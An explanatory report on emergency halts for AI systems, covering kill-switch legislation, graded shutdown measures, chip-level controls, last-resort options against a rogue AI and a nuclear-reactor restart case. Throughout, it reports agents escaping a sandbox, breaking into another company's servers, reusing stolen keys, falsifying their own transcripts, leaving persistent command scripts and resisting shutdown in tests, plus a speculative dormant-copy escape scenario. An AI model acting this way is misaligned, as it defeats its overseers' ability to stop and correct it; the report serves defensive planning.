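The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives, is one of several kill-switch proposals in the United States. Its text is dated 13 July 2026, the day Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents and a week before either company knew who they belonged to.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

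Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would have to consider whether to require milder measures, such as slowing a system or disabling one of its capabilities. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a halt would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

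Before ordering a halt, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that one of the bill's four kinds of covered incident "has occurred".

| Covered incident | Would July 2026 fit, leaving aside the exclusion for tests? |
|---|---|
| The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | No known case |
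| Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage | Probably not |
| It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguably, because agents falsified records of their actions |
| It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Yes |

Only the second requires any damage, so the government could act before people were hurt. But the Secretary must conclude that something has happened, not just seriously suspect it. A responder following the cost-loss rule might halt a system at a probability of 1%, while an official with the same evidence could not order a halt under the bill.

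### Would it have covered July 2026?

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or having it attack something, to find its weaknesses. Researchers need this exclusion so they can provoke bad behaviour without causing a national emergency. But it could also cover real attacks, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test.

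The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and agents with access to another company's servers were clearly no longer in one. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion no longer applied. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but nobody should have to settle this during an emergency. Congress could remove the doubt by having the exclusion end as soon as a system affects anything outside its test.

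Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never offered to customers. OpenAI would probably count as a covered company because of its commercial models, and the definition of covered technology does not require a model to be on sale. The company could still dispute whether an order could apply to a model with no customers or revenue.

Even if the bill had applied, it could not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI discovered its involvement on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and the 15-day limit would have allowed it to wait until 4 August to report it. The bill could have been more useful afterwards, because officials would have had to verify any shutdown by audit, inspection or similar means, and they might have found the version of the research model that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

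### Could it work in minutes?

A government order under this bill would almost certainly take hours. After recognising an incident, the company would have to report it to the department, whose staff would have to understand it, consult two other senior officials and write an order. If each of those four steps took only 30 minutes, two hours would pass before the company began the halt.

The duty to maintain a shutdown capability could help much sooner, because once a company can stop a model everywhere, its own responders can do so without waiting for the government. The duty may be the most valuable part of the bill, although the listed capabilities concern running and providing a model and do not expressly include stopping its training.

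A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would remain in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Keeping the halt in place during an appeal is right for an emergency, since a rogue system could do irreparable damage before the appeal was decided. It also makes a mistaken order expensive. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so a full shutdown lasting a week could cost it nearly $1 billion in sales, and the bill provides no compensation.

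Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger penalty equals about 15 days' revenue from the technology for a company at the bill's minimum of $500 million a year, but less than four hours' revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year. A very large company might therefore find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to comply. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

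The safeguards against political abuse are modest. The Secretary's order must be proportionate, and Congress must receive a report explaining it, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. The two officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president and need not agree. The appeals court is the only independent check, and it would act after the system had stopped.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

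The US government had already shown that it could take AI models off the market without a kill-switch law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

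*Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article from the British industry group NEPIC, attributes the withdrawal of Claude Mythos and Fable to the government's fear that people could turn them into weapons, not to a rogue AI. It adds that the decision cut off users in Britain without warning.

The episode is good evidence that a government can make a cooperative company withdraw a model, and that people who had no part in the decision may be harmed by it. It is weak evidence about an emergency that unfolds in minutes. Removing a model from sale also doesn't necessarily stop its developer from using it internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, and an order covering only customer access would not have stopped those tests.

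The withdrawal also affected how other countries think about relying on American AI. Four days later, the MP Chi Onwurah cited it in the House of Commons as a warning about Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records her describing it as a decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. If a government uses a halt to protect its own citizens, other countries may have a reason to prefer suppliers outside that government's control.

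### Britain's refusal

British politicians from several parties backed a similar power for their own government. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems running in them.

The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. This standard is closer to the cost-loss rule than the American bill is, because it allows action on a likelihood of disaster. But the power would not have covered an internal test like OpenAI's, because it would apply only to systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services.

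The amendment has stronger checks on the minister, who would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days. If officials enforced the rules by closing premises or switching off systems themselves, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation. The amendment also calls for secure communication channels and regular emergency exercises, which would be worth having even if no minister ever used the power.

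In September, peers called for emergency powers that included an AI kill switch (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused, and the Cabinet Office explained that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). It is fair to object that one switch could not end every threat, since a minister can close a data centre in Britain while the same model continues to run abroad. But that is a poor reason to have no power at all, because stopping the copies in Britain might still protect a hospital or a power station there.

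The government rejected the power to use a kill switch and chose to seek more information instead. On 19 October it proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes a much broader power to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Inspections could help officials judge a later alarm, but they don't determine who may act on it. On 30 November, Andy Burnham endorsed the aim of a kill switch when he called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

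### California, the EU and China

California is considering requiring companies to build an emergency shutoff for the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom issued executive order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, with recommendations due on 16 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers on technology and governance. They were to consider proposals including the shutoff and independent experts based inside AI companies to check their safety work. An expert inside the company could learn about an alarm much sooner than an official in Sacramento, but would need the right to demand a pause, or at least to telephone someone who has that right.

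The EU's AI Act instead gives the power to the people who supervise a system. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to let a human overseer interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to rest in a safe state. This is valuable for an AI that controls machinery, where a sudden stop can be dangerous. The requirement is not yet in effect, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product's release, so it would have done little about the July incident.

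China's National Emergency Response Plan, revised in 2025, includes AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. Such planning can help ministries and local governments coordinate during a long crisis, but a responder at a Chinese company with ten minutes to decide would still need authority from the company.

### RAND's crisis game

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how senior officials might use such authority in a crisis that had already spread. Starting in spring 2025, RAND ran the same two-hour game with four groups, whose players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of whom had served at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

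In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. Investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled, which were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

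The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both at once, so misidentifying the attacker could have ruined the response.

All four groups wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, how to disconnect them safely, or how to reach the companies that had built them, some of which were abroad. Nobody was ready to carry out the orders that the players had been arguing about. The players asked for lists of critical equipment, plans for targeted shutdowns, and manual backups. Some wanted physical switches inside the machines,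 in case the agents had taken over the software that would receive a shutdown command.

In the second half, the players also discussed attacking the agents, with options ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Players in two groups disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the scale of the threat might justify it, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

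A game can reveal gaps in a plan, but it can't show how likely the scenario is or what a real president would do. RAND designed the scenario so that the agents had already spread widely, which made a simple shutdown look hopeless. RAND also gave the players the correct explanation after a week, when real officials might still be arguing about it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would do little in this scenario, because an order to the agents' developer would not stop copies on other people's machines. The players' most practical advice was to prepare steps that would help no matter who was behind the attack, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials could order those steps in the first hour, while investigators were still looking for the culprit.

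## Choosing the least drastic measure that works

Whoever has the authority to halt an AI system still has to decide how much of it to stop. A responder can end one agent's run in seconds, or ask a data centre's owner to cut the power to every machine in the building. Broader measures usually do more damage, but a narrow one may leave the agent running elsewhere while staff believe the emergency is over.

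### Measures from narrow to broad

The times below are rough estimates, counted from the order to halt, for an operator that has prepared and practised each measure.

| Measure | What it stops | Who controls it | Likely time | What it breaks | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End one run | That agent's next action | Operator | Seconds | One task | Restart the task from its last saved point |
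| Revoke credentials | New log-ins with those passwords and keys | Operator, or the outside service that issued them | Seconds to hours | Other work that uses the same credentials | Issue new ones |
| Cut network access | Contact with other machines | Operator or cloud provider | Minutes | Work that needs outside data or tools | Reconnect |
| Slow or suspend a model | Some or all requests to it | Developer, and any cloud provider that sells it | Minutes to hours | Work of every customer who uses it | Reopen access |
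| Fall back to an older version | The new model's behaviour | Developer or customer | Minutes, if the older version is ready | Tasks the older version does badly | Switch back |
| Stop a cluster | Everything on those machines | Operator or data centre's owner | Minutes | Unrelated jobs and unsaved training | Restart and reload saved files, over hours |
| Cut power | Everything in the building | Data centre's owner or electricity company | Minutes to hours, because backup power must stop too | All customers' work, cooling, evidence in memory | Restart in stages, over hours or days |

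Feldgoise and colleagues sort such measures into intervention levels by the part of the technology they switch off. The levels range from chips and power supplies to the software and network links through which an AI system acts. Each level has "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch. Each level also offers both precise and blunt measures. A network's owner can block one address or many, and a data centre's owner can disconnect one chip or the whole site. The level therefore doesn't determine how disruptive a halt will be. Unplugging one chip may affect a single customer, while a software command that suspends a popular model affects millions.

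Some commercial products already let operators choose how much to halt. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for services that accept only the credentials MuleSoft manages, but the product presumably can't block a password the agent has stolen from someone else.

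Slowing a model, one of the graded measures in the AI Kill Switch Act, gives the responder more time to think. If an agent makes 60 requests a minute and needs 600 more to do permanent damage, the responder has ten minutes. Slowing the agent to six requests a minute extends that to 100 minutes, and harmless agents are delayed but lose no work. Slowing helps little if a single request, such as one that sends out a password, can do the damage.

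Falling back to an older version keeps a service running, but it fixes the problem only if the new model caused it. At OpenAI on 19 July 2026, a different internal model regained administrator access to servers by using keys that earlier agents had left behind, so replacing the model would not have made those servers safe.

### Matching the measure to the incident

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that, before ordering a halt, decision-makers ask where the incident is coming from, which measure or combination of measures would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The answers depend on the type of incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer may need only to block that customer's access. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at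 once.

Fewer measures are available when nobody can identify the source of an attack. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were attacking it in July, so it could only block them on its own servers.

OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July were too narrow for the incident because they closed only the routes that agents had already used. According to OpenAI, the rebuilt package service accepted fewer kinds of request, but it could still contact the internet. On 8 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents found another way to make the service send requests for them.

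Cutting the service's own internet connection would have been somewhat broader and probably much more effective. Agents could presumably still have installed packages already stored on the service, though tasks that needed new ones would have had to wait. OpenAI eventually went further and removed the service from its research sandboxes.

The failed connection attempts on 6 July also show how hard verification is. They were evidence that some routes were closed, but a proper test would have had people, or another AI system, look for new ones.

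### When no narrow measure is ready

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, apparently because it had no quick way to disable them for only some. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and covered only foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying. The law firm Steptoe points out the mismatch between an order based on nationality and a shutdown for everyone. Presumably Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in one evening. It did keep its other models running.

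AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown at 10:36 p.m., so it took at most five and a quarter hours. Anthropic could not complete it alone, because Amazon also sold access to the models through its cloud service. According to a copy of Amazon's notice on IsDown (2026), Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions. The notice is timestamped 1:26 a.m. on 13 June, with no time zone. If that was Universal Time, Amazon posted it about four hours after Anthropic received the order. Lawyers may have needed much of that time, so a rehearsed emergency halt could be faster, but responders should not assume they can suspend a model everywhere in seconds.

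Customers could switch to an older Claude model, but a writer at ServeTheHome who had been making progress on a software project with Fable 5 found the older models "much less accurate" at it. One user's experience is weak evidence about customers in general, but it suggests that an operator should test its fallback on real work before relying on it in an emergency. To halt a model for only one country, group of customers or type of task, an operator also has to build those divisions into its software beforehand.

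### Two kinds of reversibility

A responder needs to know whether a halt is reversible, and whether the harm that may follow without one is too. These considerations can favor different choices.

| | Harm of not halting is reversible | Harm of not halting is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt is reversible** | Use a narrow halt and investigate | If in doubt, use a broader halt |
| **Halt does permanent harm** | Avoid a broad halt | Compare probabilities and damage; keep essential services running if possible |

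Suppose a research agent at an invented company has read a signing key, a secret that lets its holder create valid log-ins. The responder thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is rogue. If it is, and the key gets out, outsiders will do $20 million of damage that nobody can reverse. Ending the agent's run costs $1,000 but would prevent the damage only 30% of the time, because the agent may already have passed the key to others. Freezing all 500 research agents for two hours costs $200,000 and would prevent the damage 90% of the time. The average total costs are

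one run: $1,000 + 0.2 × 0.7 × $20 million ≈ $2.8 million

all agents: $200,000 + 0.2 × 0.1 × $20 million = $600,000

The broader halt is much better, even though the agent is probably harmless. It costs $199,000 more than ending one run but prevents an additional $12 million of damage if the agent is rogue. By the cost-loss rule, the extra cost is worthwhile whenever the chance that the agent is rogue exceeds about 1.7%.

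Now suppose that a company's model serves 300 hospitals, where it handles billing and helps doctors decide which scans to read first. The responder is 90% sure that one hospital's billing agent is sending duplicate invoices. Left alone, it would take $200,000 from patients, which the hospital could refund. Suspending that agent would prevent 95% of the overcharging. Suspending the model at every hospital would prevent the rest, worth on average

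0.9 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $9,000

It would also delay urgent scans at 300 hospitals. The company could switch the model back on after two hours, but a stroke patient whose scan went unread for that long might never recover. A halt is reversible only if people can undo its effects as well as restart the machines. The narrow halt is clearly better here, even though the responder is far surer that something is wrong than in the case of the signing key.

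The effects of a pause also become harder to reverse the longer it lasts. Most customers can make up for a ten-minute pause. After several weeks, they may have missed deadlines, moved to another supplier or rebuilt their products around a different model.

### What a halt can destroy

Agents now work on long tasks, so a sudden stop can waste hours of work. AWS (2026) advertises Fable 5 as able to run for extended periods on complex tasks without intervention. If software saves each agent's progress every 30 minutes, a sudden halt loses an average of 15 minutes of work per run, or 2,500 hours across 10,000 runs. Saving every five minutes would reduce the total to about 417 hours.

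A finished model's weights are already in storage, so stopping it doesn't destroy them. During training, however, the newest weights exist only in the machines' memory until the next save, so cutting the power loses all the training since the last one. Losing that work can be expensive on a large cluster, but it is rarely a good reason to leave a dangerous system running.

Evidence in memory is also easy to lose. A running machine's memory may contain commands, open connections and unlocked keys that never reach its disk, and all of these vanish when the power goes off. A responder can save them without leaving the agent active by working in this order:

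1. Cut the machine's network connection from outside.
2. Freeze the machine, which stops every program but keeps the contents of memory.
3. Copy the memory and the disk.
4. Shut the machine down.

Only cutting the connection and freezing the machine are urgent. Copying the memory can wait, because a frozen agent can do nothing in the meantime. At one gigabyte a second, copying 60 gigabytes takes a minute. The freeze command has to come from a part of the system that the agent does not control. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, so a freeze command sent through that machine might have failed. If the operator has no safe way to freeze an agent and permanent damage may be seconds away, the responder should shut the machine down and accept the loss of evidence.

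Operators can avoid most of this problem by continuously copying logs to storage that agents can't change. OpenAI's agents could delete or falsify their own transcripts, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Saved evidence is useful only if someone reads it in time. OpenAI preserved the package service's storage on 5 July, but the leaders of its response did not learn about the agents' message board before testing resumed. Staff also need to keep such evidence away from other agents. On 19 July, a different model used keys that were in a part of the service's storage that anyone in the environment could read without logging in.

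Deleting the weights of a suspect model is rarely necessary in an emergency. OpenAI (2026) deactivated its research model, encrypted it and restricted access, which stopped its use but kept it available for later study. Keeping the weights leaves some risk of theft. Deletion removes that risk for the deleted copy, but it is irreversible.

### What sudden outages have cost

Past AI outages give a rough idea of how disruptive a deliberate halt would be. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes research at Singapore Management University on eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours and averaged about two hours. Share trading fell by roughly 10%. For comparison, earlier research found that trading fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut that affected 0.5% of US electricity customers.

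The decline appeared only about 30 minutes after an outage began, probably because investors used ChatGPT to interpret news rather than to place trades. It was sharper for companies that had released news that day. In a separate analysis, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, He found that small investors' trading volume fell 5.6% and their number of trades fell 6.3% during ChatGPT outages.

The 30-minute lag suggests that a short halt may do little harm to people who consult a chatbot occasionally. The 2023 result shouldn't be applied to agents, because their work stops as soon as the model does. A fall in trading also isn't the same as a loss to society, since some of the missing trades may have been poor ones.

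A much longer halt took place in Italy, where the privacy regulator banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 and allowed it again on 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, examines the ban's effect on share prices. Its main result, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, is that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than comparable European shares during the ban. The gap between more and less exposed Italian companies was about 1.5% over three days and 5.5% over 20 trading days. This fits the idea that a halt becomes more costly as it continues. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and some may have feared further regulation more than the loss of one chatbot.

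Customers already tolerate unplanned interruptions of several hours. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records one on 16 July 2026 that lasted three hours and 45 minutes, with most of the errors in the first hour. It affected only some users, so a complete halt of the same length would have been worse. Still, this weakens the argument that a company could never pause a model for an hour to investigate a serious alarm.

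An operator can use a planned outage to find out which tasks would need a backup in an emergency halt. People may not realise how much they rely on a tool until they lose it, which is why *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied knowledge workers who gave up language models for four days. A hospital or bank could try this with one department at a time.

### Why a halt may fail

Stopping every run an operator knows about may not end the incident. OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model for six days, and a copy on someone else's computers would have been even harder to find.

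Stolen credentials can also make a halt ineffective. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained the key that its package service used to sign log-ins. An agent with the key could create a new administrator log-in whenever staff revoked an old one, so staff had to replace the key as well as the log-ins. If an agent has used accounts at other companies, those companies may have to suspend the accounts. OpenAI (2026) found that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident.

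Programs an agent starts may keep running after the agent stops. On Hugging Face's servers, agents installed a script that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands, ran them and uploaded the results. Stopping the agent that installed the script would not have removed it, and another agent could have sent it more commands. In a separate attack on OpenAI's systems, an agent replaced a trusted software package with one it controlled. OpenAI found no sign that any other task ran the replacement, but a task that started after the agent stopped could have run it.

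The more an agent leaves behind, the less likely staff are to find everything. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six groups of programs that agents had created. If responders had a 99% chance of finding each of 28 such items, and the chances were independent, the probability of finding them all would be

0.99²⁸ ≈ 75%

At 95% each, it would be only 24%. Cutting the whole network off from the outside is safer because it confines hidden accounts and programs that staff have not yet found. The cutoff doesn't remove them, so whoever approves a restart needs evidence that they are gone.

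Gruetzemacher cites tests in which AI models resisted shutdown, so a halt should never depend on the model's cooperation.

### Chips that stop without permission

Some researchers want to build the halt into AI chips, so that it would work even if the operator refuses to act or doesn't know what is running. Mark Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop if none arrived. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" in 2024. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes another proposal, in which a second processor would hold a digital certificate that a regulator renews periodically, and a chip could disable itself if someone tampered with it.

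With such chips, officials could halt a system by withholding the next signal, even if the AI had blocked every incoming command. But lost signals would also stop harmless systems. If a chip needed a signal every minute, and each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of going missing, the chip would stop wrongly about 53 times a year. Requiring three missed signals in a row would almost eliminate these stops while adding only about two minutes to a real halt. However, real losses are not always independent, because a broken cable can block every signal for hours. A data centre that serves hospitals would therefore need at least two separate ways to receive the signals.

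*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches alongside other controls at data centres, including limits on the connections between chips. These limits could make it harder to combine many chips for one large job but leave smaller jobs running, so they might be less disruptive than stopping the chips altogether.

Critics doubt that chip controls are worth the risks. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) argues that they would make American chips more expensive and leave users worried that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computers. Hackers could also attack the system that sends the signals. In an article carried by the University of Florida (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists argue that AI kill switches in general would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and call for better testing and security instead.

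These objections are strong against giving one government a single switch for the world's AI chips, but weaker against a switch that an operator controls for its own data centre. Either kind of switch would provide little protection for years, since chips already in use would lack it. According to Axios, the think tank acknowledged that existing versions of the controls need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries would have to coordinate to put them into all of the most advanced chips.

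### When recovery is costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher divides severe loss-of-control incidents into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be "impossible". Emergency plans can help only when recovery is still possible. For the second kind, he recommends making changes beforehand so that people keep some way to regain control. For example, power stations could have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, and robots could require authorisation that an AI system can't forge.

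For incidents where recovery is possible, he proposes three classes of containment. Class 0 covers measures up to shutting down one data centre. Class 1 includes stopping cloud regions, dividing or disconnecting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 includes shutting down power and industrial production on a large scale, which could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. He reserves Class 2 mainly for when the disempowerment of humanity is imminent, and it would require approval from the highest political level.

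Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An incident that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, so stopping two or three would rarely be enough. He also describes a short period when a capable system has escaped but still depends on machines people can identify. A broad, reversible halt is especially valuable during this period, because a few hours later even a much more destructive halt might not work.

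The hardest systems to remove might leave dormant copies. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, a rogue AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When the program finds reports of the authorities lifting their restrictions, it reassembles the AI. The scenario is speculative, and running a large model across ordinary devices would be very slow, as he acknowledges.

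The distinction between costly and impossible recovery is useful for planning but hard to apply during an emergency, when nobody may know how far the AI has spread. Treating recovery as impossible too early could mean giving up while a halt could still work, so responders should assume that recovery is possible until they have very good evidence that it isn't. Governments can also make drastic measures less harmful by storing food and medicine and preparing backup power. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would then be more willing to order a necessary shutdown.

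### RAND's last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States could do quickly and alone against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. He considered electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and AI tools that would fight the rogue system, and found serious problems with all three.

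An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth can produce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At full strength, it could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But buildings weaken the pulse, and a metal-sided building without windows would reduce it tenfold. Nobody can reliably predict how many computers would fail. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take

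15 million / 100,000 = 150 explosions

High-altitude nuclear explosions meant to disable a rogue AI's hardware with electromagnetic pulses would have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the part of the atmosphere that generates the pulse. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the pulses could wreck the power grids and communications that people needed to fight the AI, while leaving shielded machines intact.

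Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Withdraw the routes.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers stopped at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of them are outside the United States, and a capable AI might build new routes through smaller networks.
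- **Disable the address book.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Local copies would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Disconnect the cables.** Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites.

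Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from individual machines while coordinating without the internet.

Vermeer thinks AI tools might be more effective, but they remain speculative. One type, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, hunter/killer AI, would search for the rogue system and delete it. The hunter would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have only stolen computing power. But to win, the hunter might need as much freedom as its target, and people could lose control of it too. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper, thinks such tools would be more useful for removing an AI after containment, because they can't immediately cut off the power or networks it depends on.

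Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, so his pessimism does not apply to them. He expects a local power cut to be better than an electromagnetic pulse when authorities can identify the machines involved. He also suggests that governments and companies could prepare to carry out many local shutdowns together instead of relying on one drastic global measure. He told Hall that local interventions could be enough for the incidents that had occurred by September 2026.

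## When to restart

An operator may have to halt a system within minutes, but the restart can usually wait. A system that has fully stopped does no new damage, so an extra day of investigation only delays its work. Suppose a paused test costs a company $50,000 a day, and restarting it with the fault still present would have a 5% chance of causing $20 million in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so the company could reasonably spend up to 20 days finding and fixing the fault.

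The pressure to restart grows as deadlines slip, and the danger seems smaller once the alarms stop. Staff may also assume that a successful halt has fixed the problem. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July 2026 before the people leading its response knew that agents had been cooperating, and agents reached the internet again within hours.

### The Salem reactor, February 1983

Staff at the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey restarted a reactor too soon because they had misunderstood how it had shut down. In an emergency, circuit breakers cut the power to the control rods, which drop into the core and stop the reaction. Salem's Unit 1 had two such breakers, and opening either one was enough to stop the reaction. Sensors could open the breakers automatically, or operators could do it by hand.

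On 22 February 1983, an electrical failure disrupted several systems and set off many alarms. The supervisor ordered a manual shutdown, but the operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back. Meanwhile, low water in a steam generator triggered the automatic shutdown system, but neither breaker opened. The manual shutdown came 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal, so the reactor stopped and nobody noticed that the automatic system had failed.

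The staff had the evidence they needed before restarting, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1983) explained in a letter to Senator Joseph Biden. A computer had printed the time of each event, but staff apparently used the printout only to check the order of events and overlooked the gap between the automatic signal and the shutdown. They concentrated on the electrical problems, and on 23 February the assistant general manager approved the restart, convinced that staff had understood and corrected those problems.

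On 25 February the water level fell again, and neither breaker opened this time either. Operators shut the reactor down by hand within about 30 seconds. It was running at only 12% of full power, so the public was in no serious danger. In the severe full-power case the regulator analysed, operators would have had about 90 seconds before rising pressure threatened valves needed for emergency cooling.

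Salem's staff discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when questions from the regulator's inspectors led them to reread the printout. NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) also describes earlier warnings, when breakers at Salem's second reactor failed in a test in August 1982 and during a real shutdown in January 1983. After the January failure, staff serviced the breakers at both reactors but classed the work on Unit 1 as unrelated to safety, so quality inspectors did not review it.

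The second restart took much longer. The NRC's safety evaluation (1983) is dated 8 April, six weeks after the second failure. The commission agreed to the restart and proposed an $850,000 fine. Commissioner Gilinsky doubted that anyone had identified and resolved the underlying causes, and complained that the documents supporting the decision left out serious management failures.

### The review after every shutdown

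In July 1983, NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* asked the operators of every US reactor how they would make sure, before restarting after an unscheduled shutdown, that staff fully understood its cause and how the safety equipment had responded. (An ATWS is a disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically.) The first review at Salem had found a cause for the shutdown but had not established whether the safety equipment worked.

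NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* sets out what the reviewers should establish before a restart:

- They know the root cause and the sequence of events.
- Staff have taken short-term steps to remedy the cause.
- The major safety systems responded within their limits.
- The review has uncovered no new safety concern, such as a fault that occurs far more often than expected.

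If the reviewers can't establish all of this, an independent group has to assess the event. The review needs at least two people, a senior licensed operator and an engineer trained to analyse such events. If either objects, the reactor stays off until a review committee has considered the case. Staff also have to preserve the physical evidence so others can check the conclusion.

Salem's new procedure let the operations manager approve a restart only when the cause was clear and all the equipment had worked. Otherwise, a committee had to investigate and the general manager had to decide. The NRC also doubted that the operators could interpret the timings on every printout, so Salem agreed to have an instrument specialist read each one before a restart. An AI operator similarly needs someone on the review who can interpret network logs and agents' transcripts, because a manager's approval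 is a weak safeguard if the manager has to take the technical findings on trust.

### OpenAI's conditions after July 2026

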